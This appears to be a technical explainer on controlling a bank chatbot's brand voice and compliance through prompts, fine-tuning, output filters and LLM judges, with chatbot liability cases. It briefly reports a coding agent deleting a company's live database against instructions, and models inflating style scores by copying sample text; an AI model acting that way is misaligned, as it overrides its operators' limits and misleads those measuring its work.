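# Enforcing brand voice and compliance in generative AI outputs: training, prompts and output filters compared

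## What is being controlled, and where a control can act

Many organisations now use language models to write to their customers in chat windows, emails and product pages. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. These organisations want the messages to sound like their own and to break none of the rules they must follow.

Brand voice is the word choice, tone, sentence shape and attitude to the reader that make an organisation's writing recognisable. Companies usually set it down in a style guide, with instructions such as "no exclamation marks" or "friendly, but never chummy". A compliance rule is a requirement that law, a regulator or company policy places on content. Examples include the duty to print a risk warning beside an advertised return and a company's own decision never to mention its rivals.

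An organisation can control the text in three main ways. It can train the model, which changes the model itself. It can prompt the model by sending it written instructions along with the customer's message. Or it can filter the finished text before the customer sees it.

### Six rules for a savings bank

Suppose a savings bank uses a language model to reply to customers in its website chat and sets six rules for the replies. Some rules are strict, meaning a program can check them exactly, and the others are fuzzy, meaning that applying them takes judgement.

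| | Rule | Voice or compliance | Strict or fuzzy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never name any of 12 listed competitors | Compliance | Strict |
| 2 | Every message that quotes an interest rate carries a fixed disclosure sentence | Compliance | Strict |
| 3 | No personal investment recommendations | Compliance | Fuzzy |
| 4 | Never promise or imply a guaranteed return | Compliance | Fuzzy |
| 5 | Warm and plain, never jokey about money | Voice | Fuzzy |
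| 6 | No exclamation marks, and an average sentence under 20 words | Voice | Strict |

A voice rule can be easier to check than a compliance rule. Rule 6 is purely about style, and a few lines of code can check it. No word list captures Rule 3, and breaking it could cost the bank far more than a stray exclamation mark would. "Share funds can fall as well as rise" is general information, while "At your age I'd put half of it in a share fund" is a recommendation. Many sentences fall between the two, and compliance officers could disagree about them.

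Even the strict rules need some decisions before a program can apply them. The disclosure sentence in rule 2 is a fixed string, but the bank has to define what triggers it. "4.1%" clearly quotes a rate, but the bank must decide whether "a little over four per cent" and "about double what you're getting now" also count. For rule 6, the code needs a definition of a sentence, or it will treat the point in 4.1 as a full stop. A ban on the word "guaranteed" would be strict, but rule 4 also covers what a message implies, and "you can't lose" implies a guarantee without using the word.

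### One message, from question to reply

A customer writes that she has £8,000 in an account at Northgate, one of the 12 listed competitors. She asks what the bank's one-year account pays and whether she should move her money. A careless reply could break each of the first four rules.

The bank's software adds a system prompt before sending her question to the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the deploying organisation places ahead of the user's messages. Here it contains the six rules in plain words and today's interest rates, which the model has no other way to know. Prompting acts before the model has produced anything. The bank can also screen the question at this stage, and Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, describe systems that then show the user a warning or a refusal instead of a generated answer.

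The software then cuts the whole text, instructions and question together, into tokens. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model itself consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training has fixed. A calculation with these weights gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score $z_i$ for how well it would continue the text, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

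$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, is a setting that concentrates the probability on the best-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. In the next step, called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. It then runs the calculation again for the next token, and continues until the reply is complete.

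Suppose the reply so far is "If you move your savings from", and the next token is "another" with probability 0.7 and "Northgate" with probability 0.2 (the figures are invented). One in five of the replies that reach this point will then break rule 1. An instruction in the system prompt changes the text the model calculates from, and might lower the 0.2 to 0.002. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples or rewards, changes the weights, so the same prompt produces different scores. Neither method brings the probability to zero, because $e^{z/T}$ is positive for any finite score. Operators often discard the least likely tokens before the draw, but this may not remove a competitor's name, because the cut-off depends only on probability and the name becomes likely when a customer has just typed it.

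Removing the 12 names from the training data could keep them out of the model's output, since Ji and colleagues point out that a model is extremely unlikely to produce a word that never occurred in its training data. But pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, often uses hundreds of terabytes of text, and nobody can predict well how editing that text will change the finished model. A savings bank also doesn't pre-train models. It starts with an existing one, so fine-tuning is the part of training it can control.

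A filter checks the finished reply before the customer sees it. It can be an exact check, which is ordinary code that searches for the 12 names or the disclosure sentence, or a guard model, which is a separate model that checks whether the reply breaks a rule. Depending on the result, the software publishes the reply, edits it, withholds it or has the model try again. Unlike training and prompting, which only change how likely the model is to produce a given reply, a filter acts on the actual reply.

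### Who answers for the reply

Courts that have considered a company's own customer chatbot have so far held the company responsible. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website in November 2022, the day his grandmother died, to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. The chatbot's answer linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not give him a refund.

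Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether the words came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees.

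Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may well have been a scripted system with no language model, though the tribunal's reasoning would be the same either way.

A more recent German case did involve generated text and bears more directly on the choice of controls. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW against Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments. A user had asked Aesthetify's chatbot whether its two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot answered yes. Neither man held the title, and the company had never claimed on its website that they did. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, based on statistical probabilities,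 so its answers were not the company's own conduct.

After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained "Facharzt" (specialist doctor), backed by a keyword filter that suppressed the word in replies. The company said that the false answers had stopped. The court took this as proof that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot to be responsible for it, and that it could reasonably have taken the same steps before launch. But Aesthetify had also advertised doctors who did hold specialist titles, and a filter on the word alone suppresses true statements about them too, which is an example of over-blocking (stopping text that the rules allow).

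The Hamm ruling is open to appeal. A Munich court has also held Google directly responsible for statements in its AI-written search summaries, as Enyo Law's *German Regional Court holds that Google is liable for answers* (2026) reports. In the United States, no similar case appeared to have been decided by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). However, California's AB 316 already bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they may still present evidence on causation and foreseeability.

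One Chinese ruling looks like a counterexample, but it concerned a chatbot's false statement about somebody else's university. The chatbot invented a campus and, when the user objected, promised to pay compensation if it was wrong. According to the news site Sixth Tone, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI cannot make legally binding declarations of intent, and that the developer had not authorised this one to make any on its behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that Chinese courts now apply a fault-based standard to such errors, and that the January 2026 judgment is final. A bank that misquotes its own rates on its own website is much closer to Air Canada's position than to that developer's.

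DLA Piper sees a possible trend in the Canadian and German decisions towards what amounts to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. That may overstate what *Moffatt* shows, since that case was decided on a failure to take reasonable care. Still, both cases were about particular answers to a particular person, and the company got no credit in either for how often its chatbot was right. The court in Hamm also threatened a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable repetition.

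### What counts as a guarantee

If a single reply can bring a claim, the bank will want to know which of its rules it can enforce on every reply. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, a paper from IBM Research, offers a grid for this. One axis runs from fuzzy to strict rules, and the other from soft to hard enforcement. Hard enforcement gives the same verdict every time and nobody can skip it. Soft enforcement makes compliance more likely without guaranteeing it, usually because it relies on a model whose output is partly a matter of chance. With the bank's rules filled in, the corners of the grid look like this:

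| | Hard enforcement | Soft enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Code searches every reply for the 12 names | An instruction in the system prompt forbids the 12 names |
| Fuzzy rule | No known method | A guard model judges whether a reply gives personal advice |

Baracaldo considers two of these corners sound: hard enforcement for strict rules and soft enforcement for fuzzy ones. The paper contrasts a list of forbidden words, which code can enforce, with the instruction "prevent hateful speech", which needs a trained model. A ban on sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, is also fuzzy. No deterministic method can enforce it, so soft enforcement is the best available. Baracaldo places some systems between these two corners. They break a complex instruction into small steps, check each step and redo any that fail. The bank would do something similar if its software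 sent back any draft whose sentences averaged 20 words or more.

The top right corner is the one to avoid. There, a strict rule that a hard mechanism could enforce is left to a polite request in the prompt, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. In the paper's example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Ordinary access controls could have stopped it. Baracaldo accepts rules in a prompt as guidance, as long as nobody mistakes them for enforcement, and recommends several independent layers of control in any case.

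A crude control is possible even in the seemingly empty bottom left corner. Code that withheld every reply containing the words "fund", "share" or "bond" would stop most personal investment recommendations. It would also stop most of the useful answers about investments, and it would miss any recommendation that avoided all three words.

A guarantee is a claim about every output. "No reply containing any of these 12 names reaches a customer" can be a guarantee if every reply passes through the check, but it covers only what the code tests. The bank's rule 1 is much narrower than "Don't discuss competitors", one of the business rules that Baracaldo collected. A reply about "the bank across the road with the green sign" discusses a competitor but contains none of the 12 names. The bank accepted a narrower rule to get one it could enforce.

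Soft enforcement has a measured breach rate instead, such as two breaches in 1,000 test replies. A low rate is useful, but breaches add up over many customers. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 replies is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. A perfect test score is not a guarantee either. A model that breaks a rule in 0.3% of its replies will still complete a 1,000-reply test without a breach about one time in twenty.

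## How voice and rule-following are measured

The accuracy of a breach rate depends on how accurately breaches are counted. For the fuzzy rules, people or models do the counting, and both make mistakes. Voice is harder to measure because replies resemble the bank's own writing to varying degrees, and evaluators have to choose how to measure that resemblance. They usually count linguistic markers, compare style embeddings, have readers compare texts blind, or use language models as judges.

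### Counting markers

A linguistic marker is a feature of style that a program can measure, such as contractions per 100 words, average sentence length or the share of function words (grammatical words like "the", "of" and "but"). The bank would run the program on a few hundred messages by its own staff, then on the model's replies, and compare the two results for each marker.

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) measured 13 markers in 300 personal stories before and after three models rewrote them to "improve" them. Contractions fell by 31% on average, commas rose by 67%, and the share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. For all three models, all 13 markers shifted towards more formal and polished prose. This shift would matter to a bank that wants to sound warm and plain, and an editor can use the counts to see what to fix.

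A difference between two counts means little unless you know how much the staff's own writing varies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore scales each difference by the normal variation between two consecutive passages of human writing. It also treats machine text as a failed imitation if it is much more uniform than human text.

Marker counts are unreliable on short texts. A 60-word chat reply may contain four sentences and one contraction, so the bank can only compare batches of replies. Van Nuenen's stories averaged 244 words, which is short for Burrows' Delta, a standard method based on the frequencies of common words. The counts also don't measure meaning, so they can't detect that a joke about somebody's overdraft breaks rule 5.

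### Style embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and it works like a set of coordinates. Ordinary embeddings place texts about similar subjects close together. A style embedding comes from a network trained to place texts by the same author close together, whatever they are about. The usual measure of how far apart two embeddings $a$ and $b$ lie is the cosine distance, which is zero when they point in the same direction:

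$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained such a network on passages from old novels. Each same-author pair came from two different books, and each different-author pair came from books on the same subject, so that the network could rely less on topic. Before training, their best network gave same-author pairs an average similarity of 0.72 and different-author pairs 0.66. After training, the averages were 0.68 and 0.27.

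Style embeddings work well on long human texts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six of them on Amazon reviews of about 700 words. With the best one, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. A same-author pair was closer than a different-author pair about 96% of the time.

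Style is much harder to measure in the bank's replies, which are short and machine-written. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how often each measure correctly identified which of two candidate texts was closer in style to a reference text. Guessing would score 50%. StyleDistance, a style embedding, was right 92.6% of the time when the wrong candidate came from a different author and a different kind of writing, but only 66.5% of the time when both candidates were the same kind of writing. Its accuracy was 57.5% when a model had written both candidates, one of them after seeing a sample of the author's work. Part of that last drop may be because models don't always imitate a sample well. But the bank also needs to tell machine-written versions apart when it compares two prompts.

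### Blind comparison by readers

In a blind comparison, a reader sees some genuine messages from the bank and two unlabeled replies to the same question, one from each prompt, in random order. The reader picks the reply that sounds more like the bank, and the result is the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the new prompt's reply. If they choose it in 60 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so even a test of that size is barely enough to tell the two prompts apart.

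Readers also disagree with each other. In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, the agreement ratio was 0.78 for preferences about content but 0.64 for preferences about style. Raw agreement can be misleading, though, because people agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two reviewers each mark 90 of 100 replies as on-brand, and they give the same verdict on 82. The agreement expected by chance is also $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is zero.

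This can happen with real brand reviews. In *Aegix Pulse* (Zhao, Chen and Chen, 2026), a paper from a company that sells content generation, two people scored social media posts for brand consistency from 1 to 5 without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was zero. If the bank's reviewers did no better, the bank would have no human standard for checking any other instrument. It would first have to agree on what "warm" means, with examples, and then test the reviewers again. Asking them to choose between two replies may also help, since Jangra and colleagues cite earlier research that found comparisons more reliable than absolute ratings.

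### Language-model judges

A language-model judge uses a written rubric to give a text a score or a verdict. In *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, the judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely a passage matched an author's style. Its instructions were to consider cues such as punctuation, rare words and humour, and to disregard the plot.

A style score alone can miss that a reply has become worse in other ways. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a judge give separate scores from 0 to 4 for the intended style, following the instruction and fluency. They combined these scores using their harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 4 have an ordinary average of 3 but a harmonic mean of 2.

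For compliance rules the judge usually gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the bank can compare its verdicts with those of people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies break rule 3, the ban on personal investment recommendations:

| | Breaks rule 3 | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Judge passes it | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged replies that break the rule, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of actual breaches that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags, here 20 of 950, or 2.1%. Overall agreement is 97%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 95%. Kappa is 0.71 for the judge measured here and zero for one that never flags anything.

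The most useful audit for the bank comes from COPAL, a test presented in *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Each of its customer questions involves several company policies at once, and its judge receives a short list of what the reply should include and avoid. For the customer with savings at Northgate, the reply might have to include the one-year rate and the disclosure sentence, and avoid naming Northgate or advising whether to move the money.

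People labelled 200 replies and found errors in 115. With the list, the judge's labels matched theirs 80.5% of the time, with a precision of 95.2% and a recall of 69.6%. With the company's whole policy, the same model's labels matched 56.5% of the time, and it missed 85 of the 115 errors. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, fell from 0.62 to 0.21. The judge had difficulty identifying which rules applied to a question, so the bank would do well to determine that before having it check a reply.

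The judge's 95.2% precision would not apply to the bank, because it was measured on audited replies of which more than half contained errors. If only 2% of the bank's replies broke a rule, the same judge's precision would be about 23%, so roughly three in four flags would be false alarms.

Validation results are more mixed for judges that score style. In *S³-Bench* (2026), a judge and four people each inferred a user's academic background from how the replies to that user were written, and the judge matched each person 79% to 83% of the time. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 89.9% agreement between judge and people, against 91.6% between people, on labels that included genre, style and tone. People agreed less on those three than on quality. On *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where the task was to spot rubric violations, kappa was 0.71 between judge and people and 0.76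 between people. But for customer-service conversations, *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that reliability depended on which quality the judge scored and how the evaluation was set up.

Measures of brand voice have the weakest support. When Zhao and colleagues ran their judge three times on each post, 97% of the brand-consistency scores stayed within one point. Adding a brand profile to the generator's prompt raised the judge's average score by 0.16 points, while the human scores, with large disagreements settled by a third reviewer, fell by 0.06. Neither change was statistically conclusive. The human reviewers agreed too little for the study to show that the judge was wrong, but similar scores across repeated runs aren't evidence that the judge was accurate.

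GPT-4.1 was the best of the judges Jangra and colleagues tested at telling styles apart. It beat the style embeddings but scored only 67.8% when both candidates were machine-written. A simple count of shared words and phrases scored 63.1%, which was not significantly lower. Newer models may do better, but the bank would have to check that on its own messages.

### Correcting the judge's count

If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the total even without knowing which verdicts are wrong. The judge flags some real breaches and some acceptable replies:

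$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{recall} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

Solving for the true rate gives a formula first used for screening tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for language-model judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

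COPAL's judge had a recall of 69.6% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%. If it flagged 10% of the bank's replies, the corrected breach rate would be $(0.10 - 0.047)/(0.696 - 0.047)$, or about 8.2%. In 1,000 replies, the judge would catch 57 of the 82 breaches and raise 43 false alarms. If it flagged 40%, missed breaches would outnumber false alarms, and the corrected rate would be 54%.

The corrected figure is uncertain because the 4.7% false-alarm rate comes from only four false alarms among 85 acceptable replies. Lee and colleagues propose an interval that accounts for this. It shows that an observed breach rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 14%, however many replies the judge reads. For rare breaches, the best way to narrow that range is to have people label more acceptable replies. Even then, this judge could not measure a breach rate of 0.1%. In 1,000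 replies, it would raise about 47 false alarms for a single real breach, and people would have to read everything it flagged.

In COPAL, Liu, Hu and colleagues had five judges assess the same chatbot replies. The judges' estimates of the error rate ranged from 33% to 70%. Correcting each estimate with that judge's own audit results narrowed the range to about 43% to 54%.

All this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new text as in the audit. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that one judge's error rates clearly differed between two models' answers to the same biology questions. Recall minus the false-positive rate, the denominator in the formula, was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Using one set of error rates for both models can make the worse one look better, and Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. If the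 bank changes its model, it should audit the judge again before comparing the old breach rate with the new one.

### When the score rises and the resemblance falls

A style score can rise while readers find the text less like the brand. Suppose the bank's staff use four contractions per 100 words and its model uses one. A score that rewards contractions improves as the model approaches four, and keeps improving at nine, when the replies sound forced. Models do overshoot. When van Nuenen asked three models to preserve the author's voice, the average size of the changes fell by 32%, but two ended up with slightly more contractions than the originals. Measuring the distance from the staff's normal range would catch overshooting.

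Copying is harder to catch because it makes a text score closer to the brand's on most measures. Gupta and Ishihara had six models imitate 100 reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro passed as the same author in 32.5% of its attempts, and no other model passed in more than 2.5%. But with the simpler of two prompts, Gemini's reviews contained 743 sentences copied exactly from the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own texts. A bank message assembled from old messages would also score well, but it might quote an outdated interest rate.

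Scoring messages one at a time also misses repetition across them, such as a repeated opening line, which a customer who gets several messages in a week will notice. Liu, Bahja and colleagues used their style embedding as the main reward for training a story writer, then graded the stories with the same embedding. The Jane Austen imitations scored 0.98 out of 1. The researchers acknowledge that the embedding may still respond to shared words and subject matter, and that training on only 50 plots can encourage repeated structures, such as similar openings.

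In each case the text improved on what the instrument measured, which is only part of a voice. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) suggests that models copy surface patterns more readily than an author's themes and rhetorical strategies. For a bank, those strategies include how soon a message gives the bad news. If the bank uses one score to choose between prompts or to train a model, it needs to check the result with a different instrument, preferably readers who know its messages well.

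## Training a model on the brand's writing and rules

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a model that already writes fluently so that it becomes more likely to write the way the bank does. The bank can train the model on approved replies, on pairs of better and worse drafts, or with a program that scores its output.

### Learning from approved replies

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples that pair an input with the reply the bank would have wanted. The training software runs through each approved reply token by token and looks at how much probability the model gave to the token that comes next. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

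$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input (the system prompt and the customer's question) and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of the approved reply. $p_\theta(y_t \mid \dots)$ is the probability the model gives token $y_t$ after everything that precedes it. The loss would be zero if the model gave every approved token a probability of 1.

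At each position, the loss pushes the approved token's score up with a strength of $1 - p$ and every other token's score down with a strength of $p$, where $p$ is that token's current probability. In the reply that began "If you move your savings from", "another" had a probability of 0.7 and "Northgate" 0.2. If the approved reply continues with "another", training pushes that score up with a strength of 0.3 and the score of "Northgate" down with a strength of 0.2. The correction weakens as the mistake becomes rarer, so once the probability of "Northgate" has fallen to 0.002, the push against it is only 0.002. The loss also has no special penalty for "Northgate" compared with other words the approved reply doesn't use, because nothing in the example marks the name as forbidden.

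Old staff emails contain plenty of approved writing but often no question to pair it with. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, solved the same problem for novelists. They cut each author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained the model to recreate the excerpt from the description. The bank could reduce an old email to its bare facts and train the model to write the email from them. Because the input supplies the facts, the model would mainly learn how the bank words them.

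A language model can also write the training examples. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted a customer-facing voice assistant to sound conversational. They had one model write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then simplify each answer until it reached 75 on the Flesch reading-ease scale. After fine-tuning on just 100 of these examples, most versions of their small model scored at least 60 on more than 90% of their answers. Without fine-tuning, the model consistently fell short, even with a system prompt asking for a conversational tone. The Flesch score depends only on word and sentence length, so the result is encouraging evidence that fine-tuning could help the bank enforce the sentence limit in rule 6, but very little evidence about warmth.

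### Learning from pairs of drafts

Suppose a customer asks whether she can withdraw money early from the one-year account. One draft reads, "You can't take money out before the year is up, so please keep back anything you might need." Another reads, "Your money's off on a year's holiday, so no peeking!" Both give the right answer, but the joke in the second breaks rule 5. Supervised training on the first draft would not show the model what is wrong with the second.

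Preference training uses both. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, the loss for each pair is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The better draft is $y_w$ and the worse one is $y_l$. The model in training assigns them probabilities $p_\theta$, and a frozen copy from before training assigns them $p_{\text{ref}}$. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift is enough to bring the loss close to zero.

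At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better draft while halving that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms, so it can fall while both drafts become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor. The bank therefore can't rely on a falling loss and has to read what the trained model writes.

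Pairs of drafts suit the vague rules, because comparisons may be more reliable than ratings for these. But two drafts usually differ in several ways, so if the better draft in most pairs is also shorter, the model may just learn to write shorter drafts.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Liu, Bahja and colleagues, whose style embedding the previous section described, used a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to imitate four novelists. For each prompt, the software samples a group of $G$ texts (16 in their case), gives each one a reward $r_i$, and works out how far it lies above or below the group's average:

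$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Without the details that limit the size of each step, training then increases:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

Texts $y_i$ with a positive $A_i$ become more probable, and the others become less probable. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

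The reward itself was a weighted sum:

$$r_i = 0.6\,S_i + 0.3\,C_i + 0.1\,E_i$$

The embedding measured similarity to give the style score $S_i$, and another model graded the storytelling to give the content score $C_i$. Ordinary code gave the completeness score $E_i$ by checking the length and whether the story ended with "THE END". After training, a model with 8 billion weights scored 0.96 for Mark Twain's style, 0.82 for Thomas Hardy's and 0.81 for Charles Dickens's. A model about 15 times larger, given only instructions, scored 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37. The same embedding produced both the training rewards and these scores, so the size of the gap proves little. The lower scores for Hardy and Dickens may be more informative. The researchers attributed them to features that the model failed to keep, such as Hardy's dialect and Dickens's bits of French. A bank's voice may also depend on a few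 phrases that occur in only some of its messages.

The bank could add its exact checks to a reward like this one, but in a weighted sum, a high score elsewhere can offset a broken rule. If the disclosure sentence added 0.1 to the reward, a reply without it could make up the difference by scoring 0.17 higher on style. The bank could make breaches rarer by instead giving a reward of zero to any reply that breaks a strict rule.

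Liu, Bahja and colleagues tried five values of the penalty $\beta$ and settled on 0.0005, which lets the model move almost freely away from its starting point. Larger penalties brought little improvement, and training often went wrong partway through. A penalty that small may be fine for fiction, but a bank relies on behaviour the starting model already has, such as refusing to help with fraud.

### Adapters and the bank's training data

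All three objectives can change every weight in the model, which means billions of numbers. Most of the experiments in this section changed far fewer, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and adds a correction built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is a small number that the bank chooses, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it needs 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which are saved as a small file called an adapter. The bank can switch the adapter off to get the original model back, and could keep one adapter for chat and another for complaint letters.

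The bank probably needs fewer examples than it might expect. Marquardt and Brule got most of their effect from 100 examples. When Chakrabarty and colleagues imitated novelists, the amount of text available for an author had almost no bearing on how well readers liked the result, although even the smallest collection was an author's complete works. At the 25 dollars per million tokens that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, one training pass through 1,000 examples of 300 tokens would cost 7.50 dollars. Paying staff to check those examples would cost the bank much more.

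A reasonable set would contain several hundred ordinary questions with approved replies, pairs of drafts for rule 5, and awkward questions for rules 3 and 4, such as "So I can't lose, right?" The bank should also keep some messages out of training and use them for testing, because a model can score higher when its output is compared with text it was trained on. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) trained each adapter on up to eight comments by one person. Language-model judges then compared a new text from that adapter with one from somebody else's and chose the one closer to the person's writing. The judges chose the right adapter 75.4% of the time when the person's comments had been used in training, but 63.4% of the time when they had not.

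The model will reproduce some of its training data word for word. When Jung and An had their adapters rebuild training comments from bullet points, 46.4% of the outputs were exact copies of the original comments. Copying was rare on new subjects, but the bank should still remove customers' names and account details before training. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found that a model is more likely to memorise a passage if parts of it recur elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. This helps with the disclosure sentence, which the model has to reproduce exactly and which would appear in hundreds of examples. But if hundreds of old replies quote an interest rate of 4.1%, the model may keep quoting it after the rate has changed. The bank can reduce this risk by stating a rate in the input of every example and varying it, so that the model learns to copy the rate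 it is given.

### Does training capture a voice better than prompting?

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the most thorough test with human readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief as the writers, which consisted of 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed outline of the content. This produced 150 pairs of one human and one machine excerpt. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the 50, which produced another 90 pairs.

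The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. The writers never judged their own work. When judging style, both groups also saw the real author's passage.

| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the machine's excerpt | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style, expert readers | 29% | 74% |
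| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
| Better written, expert readers | 27% | 58% |
| Better written, general readers | 57% | 70% |

The figures in the right-hand column come directly from the study, and those in the middle column are calculated from its odds ratios. For expert readers' judgement of style after fine-tuning, the odds ratio is 8.16, which means they preferred the machine's text 74% of the time, or a little under three to one. The preference is not eight to one because the ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, which squares the preference.

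Part of the explanation may be that fine-tuning removed habits that readers associate with AI. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The prompted excerpts that the detector flagged with the most confidence were also the least popular with expert readers, and cliché density accounted for about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés contributed almost nothing.

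A companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, gives the results for the same 28 experts in another form. The experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases when the models worked from a prompt, and the machine's excerpt in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The paper's 131 lay judges preferred the machine's writing under both conditions.

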